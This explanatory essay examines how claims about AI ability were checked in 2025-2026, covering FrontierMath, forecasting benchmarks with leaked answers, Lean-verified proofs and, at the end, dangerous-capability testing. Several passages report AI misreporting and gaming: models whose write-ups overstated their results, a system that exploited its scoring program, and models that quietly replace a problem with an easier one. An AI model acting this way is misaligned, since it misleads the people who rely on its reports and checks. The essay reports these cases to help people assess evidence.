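Scores on FrontierMath have risen sharply since the argument over o3. When Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

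Epoch AI had revised the problems because many contained mistakes. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked the problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported in June that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 41 private problems and 2 public ones. A score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

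A review that relies on AI may be better at finding errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them. That could make scores on the revised test slightly too high, but it cannot explain much of the rise. Even if GPT-6 Astra had failed all seven of the removed problems, it would have solved 40 of 48, or 83%. The errors had also lowered some earlier scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a faulty grader had been rejecting correct solutions to one Tier 4 problem.

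OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can learn and reason as people do. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers objected that the model's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. This is a reasonable objection to Brockman's suggestion, and it means that users who write their own prompts may get worse results. But it is a weak objection to the mathematics score, because a correct answer to an unpublished problem is correct however the prompt was written.

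Mathematicians are also using these models in their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Models have since helped prove famous open problems.

Models can still be unreliable at much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* showed this by requiring 16 correct answers out of 16. The best models were right about 97% of the time on single tries. If each try were independent, they would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure, 86%, is higher because a model tends to fail the same prompts repeatedly and get most of the others right every time.

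Repeated testing also makes small differences between models look much bigger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when models had to be right every time, though part of this gap came from refusals to answer. About 73% of all the models' wrong answers were visual errors, such as miscounting objects. More reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Switching one Gemini model from low to high reasoning effort raised its score by 42 points on the mathematical questions but only 3 on the visual ones.

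The best model on one test may not be the best at another kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. But when staff graded the work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models fully met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Claude Fable 5.2 ninth.

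Epoch AI's staff had to read the work to find these weaknesses, which included relying on first attempts and missing the key findings. A model's own account of its work is a poor substitute for that reading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. They already knew of it, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

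## Forecasting: past questions against future ones, 2024 to 2026

Leaked answers are an even bigger problem in tests of forecasting. The quickest way to test a forecasting program is to ask about past events, but the testers then have to keep the outcomes hidden from it. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tested a program this way and announced that it was superhuman. Critics soon found ways the answers could have leaked, and the program did much worse on other questions. By the summer of 2026, newer systems had roughly caught up with a team of professional forecasters on questions about the future.

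### The claim about FiveThirtyNine

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced FiveThirtyNine, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It searches for news about a question, summarises the facts, and weighs reasons for and against the event happening. It then adjusts for the news media's preference for bad and sensational stories, and checks its estimate again before giving a probability.

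Phan and colleagues tested it on 177 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The answers were already known. They believed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and they limited the program's searches to articles published before a cutoff date. They reported an accuracy of 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

The crowd's forecast is a median of everyone's forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. It is hard to beat because individual mistakes partly cancel out. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis by Metaculus, it has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. Phan and colleagues argued that such crowds are mostly superhuman, so a program that matches one is superhuman too. Their announcement gave no scores for individual forecasters. The program's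 lead over the crowd was only half the stated margin of error, so even if nothing had leaked, the test showed a tie.

### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25.

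The Brier score rewards forecasters for giving the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks an event is 70% likely. Answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while answering 100% gives 0.30, which is worse.

The announcement did not define "accuracy". A reader who commented on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, guessed that it was the average probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. By that measure, a forecaster could raise its accuracy by exaggerating. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% gives an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%, while a forecast of 100% gives 70%.

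The program's Brier score, however, was worse than the crowd's, at 0.0999 against 0.0952, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus. The program moved ahead, to 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, which adjusts every forecast with a formula fitted to earlier results. If a program tends to be too cautious, for example, the formula might change 70% to 78% and 30% to 22%. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asked whether the program would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same adjustment.

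### How answers leak into old questions

One of the program's test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter on LessWrong searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, but its publisher had updated it in April 2024 with news of the events being forecast. The program's code checked the publication date in a page's hidden tags, and this page's tags also gave 2022.

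Removing updated pages would not be enough. Another commenter pointed out that if Israel attacks, old articles that predicted an attack attract more readers and rise in the search results above those that predicted peace. A program that reads the top results then gets a hint about the outcome, even if it reads only old articles. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), an audit of this problem, recommends stronger safeguards or copies of the web frozen at a known date.

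The model also had more information than the team had assumed. GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as the new speaker of the US House of Representatives, although his election in late October 2023 was the subject of a Metaculus question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that it also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023. Telling a model to ignore such information does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models that had to act as if they had no information about past events had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that actually had none.

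Danny Halawi, who had led a longer study of AI forecasting earlier that year, ran the team's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The program scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, where lower is better. The program's score was about halfway between the crowd's and that of someone who always answers 50%.

Sample size does not explain the difference between the two tests. If the gap between the program's score and the crowd's has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the standard error is 0.015 for the original 177 questions, far more than the program's adjusted lead of 0.002. For Halawi's 324 questions, the standard error is 0.011, and the program's deficit of 0.054 is almost five times that. Halawi's questions were also in the past, and the search results could still have leaked answers. But leaks would normally have helped the program, which makes its loss more convincing.

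The choice of questions probably mattered too. The crowd's much better score on the original 177 suggests that those questions were easier, and differences in skill show up less in scores on easy questions. If everyone gives a 5% chance to something that doesn't happen, everyone scores 0.0025. The team said little in its four-page technical report about how it had chosen the questions.

### What the authors replied

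One of the report's authors answered that the team had screened out leaks more carefully than the critics implied. The commenter who had found the Israel article later confirmed that the code looked for tags showing when a page was last updated, but doubted that those tags were reliable. Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS and a co-author, continued to defend the word "superhuman". The announcement says that the word meant accuracy at around the level of the crowd, not superiority in every respect, and that the program's forecasts were not always consistent. One reader got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance before 2040, although the chance can't be lower for the later date.

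FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledged that a simple superhuman program would make much of its work obsolete. It withdrew one of its criticisms because it had misread how the team averaged its results. It conceded that AI programs could already be better than average forecasters, and even experienced ones, but thought it very unlikely that any had come close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users. A reader objected that the crowd is an unfairly high bar for the word "superhuman". That may be true in general, but Phan and colleagues had based their claim on matching the crowd, and Halawi's test is good evidence that their program did not.

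Schoenegger and colleagues used too loose a standard when they reported in 2024 that a group of language models rivalled a human crowd. As FutureSearch points out, they counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081. The human crowd scored about 0.19, so by this standard it was also equivalent to someone who always answers 50%, which gives a score of 0.25.

Metaculus offered to pay the program's running costs if CAIS entered it in a live tournament. In a prospective test like this, entrants may search the web freely, and the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows which forecaster those questions will favour.

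### ForecastBench, the public and the superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024) is a benchmark made up only of questions about future events. Half of its yes-or-no questions are generated automatically from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Each human group's forecast is the median of its members' answers.

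The public's median forecast once ranked second, behind only the superforecasters, but by October 2025 so many models had passed it that it ranked 22nd. The superforecasters still led OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scoring 0.081 to its 0.101 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this had probably happened already, but that the results fit a tie better than an AI lead.

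The superforecasters had not made any new forecasts for the benchmark since 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would compare with models answering different questions. That estimate depends on how hard it judged each set of questions to be. If it judged the 2024 questions to be 0.02 easier than they were, the superforecasters would look 0.02 worse than they are, an error as large as their whole lead over GPT-4.5. Hatch makes the same objection in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* and calls for a proper competition. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

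The comparison is also unfair to the models because, as a commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future* noted, it sets a single model against the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A model could lose to that median and still beat most of the individual superforecasters.

Forecasters can also get help on live questions, by copying other people's predictions. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on its market questions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. A good score on those questions may therefore reflect the bettors' skill more than the model's.

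### Professionals against bots

Metaculus hides the human forecasts from AI programs so that they can't copy them. Since 2024 it has run tournaments in which these programs, or bots, answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. It picks the professionals for their records on the site and their clear explanations. In spring 2026, 173 bots entered, and 99 questions went to both the bots and the professionals. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes.

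Metaculus compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. It picks those ten by their results on separate questions, so a bot cannot get onto the team through lucky answers to the questions that count. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members'. The bots' score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots say 70%, the professionals say 80% and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41, because the professionals were more confident and wrong.

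| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 is like giving a 49% probability to outcomes the professionals gave 60%. The bots' exact score for summer 2026, −0.26, is like giving those outcomes 59.8%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The interval in the last row of the table follows from that figure.

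Two groups can be statistically tied even when one is better. The professionals' lead at the end of 2024 was not statistically significant either, and one reader of *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* admitted to concluding that the bots were almost as good. Over the next two seasons the gap doubled. The tie in 2026 is more believable because the measured gap was close to zero twice in a row, but the summer result alone is still consistent with a lead of several points for either side.

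The tie also applies only to a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1 against the professionals. Ranked individually, professionals took the top four places that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August, while the summer contest was still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

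The Cup ranks individual entrants, so a high placing does not show that AI can beat a crowd or a team of professionals. With so few questions and so many entrants, winning also takes luck. Lower placings can be misleading too, because most people answer only some of the questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half.

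The human baseline is changing too, because forecasters, including the professionals, now use language models. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on the older GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The bots may therefore have tied with professionals who were already using AI.

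## Mathematics: from graded answers to machine-checked proofs, 2025 to 2026

A valid proof stays valid however many failed attempts came before it, so mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to check a claim about AI. In 2025 such claims were often hard to check because companies picked their own graders or announced results before specialists had looked at them. By late 2026 developers were publishing many of their most important proofs in a form that a computer can check, which settled most arguments about whether those proofs were correct. People still argued about whether the results were new and how much of the work the AI had done.

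### Gold-level scores at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models solved five problems and failed the sixth.

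The contest's official coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its own, and they had to agree on every score. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' marking scheme, which is not public, and that one lost point would have turned OpenAI's gold into silver. This was a fair objection to the exact score. But OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone could check them for mistakes, and mathematicians who read them generally accepted them.

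The official grading did not cover the conditions under which the models worked. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students would also do much better if their team leader could, for example, give them several days, let them work together, submit only the best of their attempts, and quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Publicly available models did much worse at the time. The best one that the MathArena project tested on the same problems got 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal.

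Even taken at face value, a gold-level score was not superhuman. About one in ten of the 630 students won gold, and five got full marks.

### Open problems that someone had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems.

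A list like Bloom's can make a program that is good at searching the literature seem good at mathematics. Suppose a list has 600 open problems, and the solutions to 5% of them are in papers the list's owner has never seen. A program that can search the literature perfectly but can't prove anything would appear to solve 30. Finding those papers is useful, since they may be decades old and use different terms, but it isn't evidence that the program can solve a problem nobody has solved.

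OpenAI's next big Erdős claim held up. In May 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that, in a set of points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine mathematicians checked the model's counterexample and rewrote it in a shorter form. One of them was Bloom, whose agreement carries extra weight because he had exposed the previous claim. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, confirms that the argument is correct and says that it relies crucially on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to earlier mathematicians.

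### First Proof

A project called First Proof avoids hidden solutions by using questions whose answers mathematicians have recently found but not yet published. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and nobody formally validated the results. Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reports that in the stricter second round, in June, anonymous experts in each field graded four systems on ten new questions. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others came from academic groups at UCLA, Princeton and ETH Zurich. None matched the standard of a top mathematician. The systems also produced false information, even though the organisers had told them to double-check their references.

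Two of the strongest candidates, Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, did not take part. The organisers admitted only systems for which they could rule out human help. This rule made the test more reliable evidence of what the four systems could do alone, but it also made the results less informative about what the best AI could do.

The test also favored people, because it included only questions that a person had already solved, which guaranteed people a perfect score. They had chosen the questions themselves and may have worked on them for months. The test could show how many of these questions AI could solve, but not whether AI could solve problems that people had failed to solve.

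Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented results on ten problems, most of which had been open for at least a decade. The results came from an internal version of Astra newer than any model in the June test. This time, OpenAI chose which results to publish. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, notes that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution but did not say how many problems it had tried without success. Leaving out the failures makes the model look more reliable than it is, but does not affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

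### How a proof assistant works

Expert graders are slow and can miss mistakes in long arguments. In 2019 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, wrote a proof so complicated that he was not sure it was right. A year later he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether it could be typed into Lean, a proof assistant. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Lean had confirmed the proof.

To use a proof assistant, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Other software may help find the proof or fill in routine steps. The result is a complete chain of tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. In the proof assistant Lean, the author can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Lean will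 report the gap.

Machine checking gives mathematics a better way out of the experimenter's regress than most fields have. Mathematicians agree on the kernel's rules before anyone runs a disputed proof through it, and a sceptic can repeat the check on another computer. Bad claims can also fail quickly. In an online discussion between Buzzard and Kontorovich (2026), Buzzard recalls a supposed advance on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. He lost interest on the first day because the Lean code offered as evidence did not compile.

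A proof can also depend on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs use only three standard ones. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, but Lean can list every axiom that a theorem uses. A separate tool, comparator, checks that a submission proves the intended statement and uses only permitted axioms.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

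The kernel has no way to check whether a formal definition means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A number *p* is prime if it is greater than 1 and every divisor *d* of *p* satisfies

*d* = 1 or *d* = *p*

Suppose someone makes a small slip in the last part and types

*d* = 1 or *d* ≤ *p*

No divisor of a positive number is larger than the number itself, so the faulty definition counts every number above 1 as prime. Any even number *n* above 2 is then the sum of the "primes" 2 and *n* − 2. For example, 100 = 2 + 98, although 98 is 2 × 49. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of this theorem, which is true under the faulty definition but is not Goldbach's conjecture.

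Someone looking for the mistake should therefore read the definitions before the proof. The definitions may take up only a page, while the proof may take up thousands. It also helps to test a definition on easy cases. Checking whether 9 is prime under this definition would reveal the problem immediately.

Language models make this kind of mistake more likely. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Thomas (2026) quotes Derek Jones's warning that a model may replace a problem with an easier one without proving the two equivalent. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of them had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

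The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. A more serious one came to light a few days later. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar used AI to "disprove" a well-known conjecture with a proof that had no gaps but exploited a flaw in the kernel. The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Until then, according to Lean, the flaw could have made the kernel accept any theorem, even if the user ran comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug outside the kernel could make Lean display check marks next to a nonsense proof.

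These bugs are worrying because an AI system rewarded for passing a check may learn to exploit flaws in it, as Sakana's did with its scoring program. The best protection is to rerun a proof with both the repaired kernel and a checker written by other people. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the July flaw. Kumar showed that a single fake proof could exploit both that flaw and a different bug in nanoda, but by then nanoda's bug had been found independently and fixed.

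Buzzard had a similar worry when Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Buzzard was leading a project to write a proof in Lean. Claude's version had about 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof, since a trick would probably need such lines. The agent found about 100. Buzzard read them himself, judged them harmless, and concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

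### The dispute over the Connes rigidity conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten results in August 2026 disproved a conjecture that the French mathematician Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. The conjecture concerns groups, which are collections of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Mathematicians can use a group to build a larger object called its group von Neumann algebra. The conjecture is about when the group can be recovered from this algebra.

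Different groups sometimes have the same algebra. The possible turns of a four-position dial form a group of four elements, and so do the possible flips of two light switches. These groups are different because any combination of flips, done twice, leaves the switches as they were, but a turn of one position has to be done four times to bring the dial back. Their algebras are the same because, when a finite group's elements can be combined in any order, the algebra depends only on how many elements there are.

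Connes conjectured that different countable groups cannot have the same algebra if they are ICC, which makes them infinite and very far from commutative, and have Kazhdan's property (T), a form of rigidity. OpenAI's model built infinitely many different groups of this kind with the same algebra. The company published complete Lean proofs of all ten results, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains the construction. Each group combines a commutative group *D* with another group *H* that acts on it. The group's algebra preserves how *H* acts on a space derived from *D*, but it can lose *D*'s own rule for combining elements. The model kept *H* the same and used two versions of *D*. In one, every element combined with itself gives the identity, as with the switches. The other contains elements that take four steps to return to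 the identity, as with the dial. No element of *H* except the identity ever returns to it, so only one of the two complete groups contains an element of order four, which means the groups are different even though their algebras are the same.

By mid-September J. L. Nielsen had published a paper arguing that the disproof was invalid because OpenAI's formal definitions did not match the conjecture. In the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Nielsen describes following the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and finding "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen also checked both objections in Lean and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

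Both sides therefore had Lean code that compiled, which is not a contradiction because each may have proved a true theorem about its own definitions. Running the code again would not have helped, because the question was whether OpenAI's formal definitions of the groups and algebras matched what Connes had in mind. That is for people who know the subject to judge.

Two other counterexamples refute the conjecture without relying on OpenAI's proof. Zhou found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's groups use the same *D* and *H* and differ only in how *H* acts on *D*. The proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, with selected parts checked in Lean, and Zhou thanks several mathematicians for reading or commenting on it. A paper hosted by Anthropic, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann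 algebras*, gives the other counterexample. One of its two groups is a standard textbook example, and the argument takes about ten pages. Because the conjecture covers all groups of a certain kind, one counterexample is enough to refute it, and a mistake in OpenAI's Lean definitions would not affect these two.

Specialists have accepted OpenAI's own proof too. Zhou would have had sole credit for the disproof if OpenAI's had failed, but describes OpenAI's construction in detail and treats it as valid. In November, "C*-algebras constructed using acyclic groups" (Curda, Hua and Slutsky, 2026) cited both Zhou's and OpenAI's results as breakthroughs. The reference work MathWorld lists the conjecture as disproved in its entry "Connes's Rigidity Conjecture" (Weisstein). Nielsen was right that a Lean proof is only as good as its definitions, but wrong that the conjecture remains open.

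The disproof may be less surprising than it sounds. According to Zhou, mathematicians had come to think the original conjecture was too broad and had formulated a narrower version about a family of groups called higher-rank lattices. The counterexamples do not settle the narrower version.

### Navier–Stokes: a proof that few people can follow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth under these equations is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem by finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite. Its researchers had used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. An OpenAI researcher said the computing cost millions of dollars (Wright, 2026, *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*).

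People complained mainly that they could not learn much from the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense*, calls it technically correct but nearly incomprehensible. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting to be useful to the field. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it.

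None of this casts doubt on the answer, but it matters because mathematicians want a proof to contain ideas they can use elsewhere. A correct proof may not give them any until someone rewrites it, as nine people did for the unit distance conjecture. Some AI results need no such rewriting. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about functions built from polynomials, fitted into a short social media post in July 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that earlier attempts to prove the conjecture contained subtle errors. Checking a counterexample of this kind takes only routine algebra.

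The Navier–Stokes result also led to an argument over credit. OpenAI said it had begun work after hearing a rumour that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had made a breakthrough on a related problem. The two had used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI's approach sounded suspiciously like theirs. When he asked whether the model had access to their Codex logs, an OpenAI researcher told him that it had not looked up user data, but did not answer a question about training.

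OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If the model did learn from that data, this contamination would reduce the AI's share of the credit but would not affect whether the proof is correct. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't examine the training data.

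OpenAI was more secretive about another Millennium Problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. Lausson (2026), in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*, reported on 27 October that OpenAI had announced a proof but shown it only to five physicists it had chosen. A group of nine mathematicians called on the company to publish without delay. Showing a proof only to selected readers has the same weakness as OpenAI's Olympiad grading, and this time nobody else could look for mistakes.

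### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, apart from some easily described exceptions. These zeros are closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, along with 17 million lines of Lean.

No one could have read the whole proof, which would take about 97 years at one line a minute for eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, had contained a formal statement of the hypothesis for years, so people already had a version that was not written to suit this proof.

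Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, ran separate computer checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), he confirmed the original result and an extension of it to a larger family of functions. He also confirmed a shorter version, with 76,000 lines, that Alpöge's side had posted on 25 November. At the same speed, that version would take about five months to read.

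*The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) recounts how a supposed debunking of the proof still spread widely online. Because the code was public, such a claim was much easier to deal with than Kasparov's suspicions about Deep Blue. Anyone who doubted Anthropic could run the proof, and those who believed it was wrong could be asked to identify a faulty definition or step.

Readers still need to know which claims a Lean proof covers. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers describe spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere in shape but differ in a subtler property called smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. That proof doesn't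 cover the papers' broader claims, such as that infinitely many of these spaces exist, so mathematicians still have to check those in other ways.

### New results, old ideas and shared credit

A proof can be new even if most of its ingredients are old. OpenAI's August release included the first known non-sofic group, a kind of infinite group that can't be approximated by finite ones in a certain way. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) writes that he was astonished by the result and happy that his own work with Gábor Kun was decisive in a crucial step. He had long hoped for an important application of that work but had not found the right setting. The model found one, and human mathematicians make discoveries of this kind too.

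How much the AI did varies from case to case. Zhou credits GPT-5.6 Sol and a system of AI agents with most of the construction, under Zhou's mathematical guidance. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". These are the participants' own accounts, and a Lean file doesn't record who had which idea. Full prompts and logs would be better evidence, but Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published prompts for only ten of its 372 results in October.

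If an AI system solves a problem that many experts have tried and failed to solve for decades, researchers don't need to recruit people for a human baseline, because the system has already done something those experts couldn't. But this doesn't show that the system is better than mathematicians at problems in general. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems to get its 372 results, a rate of about 9%. Counting only the 63% that OpenAI describes as full solutions, the rate is about 6%. This is a remarkable record on unsolved problems, but nobody knows how a group of mathematicians would have done on the same 4,000 problems with a comparable budget.

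## Claims that a model is dangerous, 2025 to 2026

Anyone who doubts a machine-checked proof can download it and rerun the check, but this is rarely possible when the claimed ability is harmful. A company that says its model can break into computers cannot publish an unrepaired flaw as evidence without helping attackers. Researchers have therefore tested such claims using simulated networks, written exams and experiments with volunteers.

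### Why harmful abilities are hard to check

Testers usually cannot run the most direct tests, such as letting a model attack a working hospital or help a stranger make a virus. They use substitutes, so their results are useful only to the extent that the substitutes are realistic.

If testers wrongly call a model dangerous, its developer may withhold it from people who would use it for defence or medicine, and if they wrongly call it harmless, people may get hurt. If a missed danger would do 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, treating the model as dangerous leads to less expected harm whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%.

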